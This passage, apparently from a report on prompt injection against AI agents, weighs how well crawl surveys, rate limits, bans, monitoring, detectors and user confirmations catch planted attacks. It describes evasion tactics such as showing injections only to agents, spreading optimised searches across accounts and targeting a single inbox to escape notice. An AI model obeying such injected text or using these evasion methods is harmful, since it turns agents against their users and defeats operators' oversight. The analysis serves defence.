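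The surveys also cover only some of the places where an attacker can write. Common Crawl holds no private emails, calendars or company documents, and few pages from social media. A site can show an injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, including the crawler. A targeted email to one company's assistant, where an attacker has most reason to optimise, would not appear in any of these data.

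Short attacks are also easy to miss. A crawler that visits a page once a month has about a one in 30 chance of catching an injection that is online for a single day, but will almost certainly catch one that stays up for years. Of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues could find in an archive from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. This share may reflect which injections a crawl catches as much as how long a typical injection lasts.

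The surveys are therefore good evidence that most openly visible injections on public pages use crude templates. They provide little evidence about how many optimised attacks exist. They also can't measure how often injections succeed, because the effect occurs inside somebody else's agent.

### Rate limits, monitoring and bans

Operators can also slow the search by limiting requests. If a service allows each account 50 requests a day, an evolutionary search with 800 attempts would take 16 days, and the 15,000 queries used to train PISmith would take 300. An attacker with 20 accounts could finish the training in 15 days, so the limit works only if the operator can link accounts that belong to the same person.

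Rate limits don't protect the victims of a planted text, because the victims make the requests. Rate limits are also hard to apply to the search for a retrievable prefix, because the search takes 150,000 measurements, while a customer who indexes a large document collection sends millions of texts to the same service.

Banning an account works only against an attacker who has one. The author of a planted web page may never have used the service, or may have practised on an openly released model. The operator can still block the page or the sender's address, which forces the attacker to plant the text somewhere else.

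Monitoring may do more to stop these attacks. If thousands of agents read a page, the operator has thousands of chances to notice an attack on it. OpenAI says that it looks for attacks across its whole service, reproduces the methods it finds and trains its defences on them. An attacker who plants a text widely may therefore shorten the time it keeps working, while one who targets a single inbox gives the operator far fewer chances to notice.

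The best detector in *BrowseSafe++* wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in HTML form. If eight pages in a million contain an injection, it would raise about 13,500 false alarms for every eight injections. The true ratio is probably less extreme, because surveys miss some injections and the harmless test pages may be harder to judge than ordinary ones. But an operator who automatically blocked every flagged page would still mostly block harmless ones.

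Asking the user is less disruptive when the agent is about to do something important. Atlas is designed to ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. An attentive user who sees a request to send a resignation letter will refuse and may report it, which would give the operator a copy of the attack.
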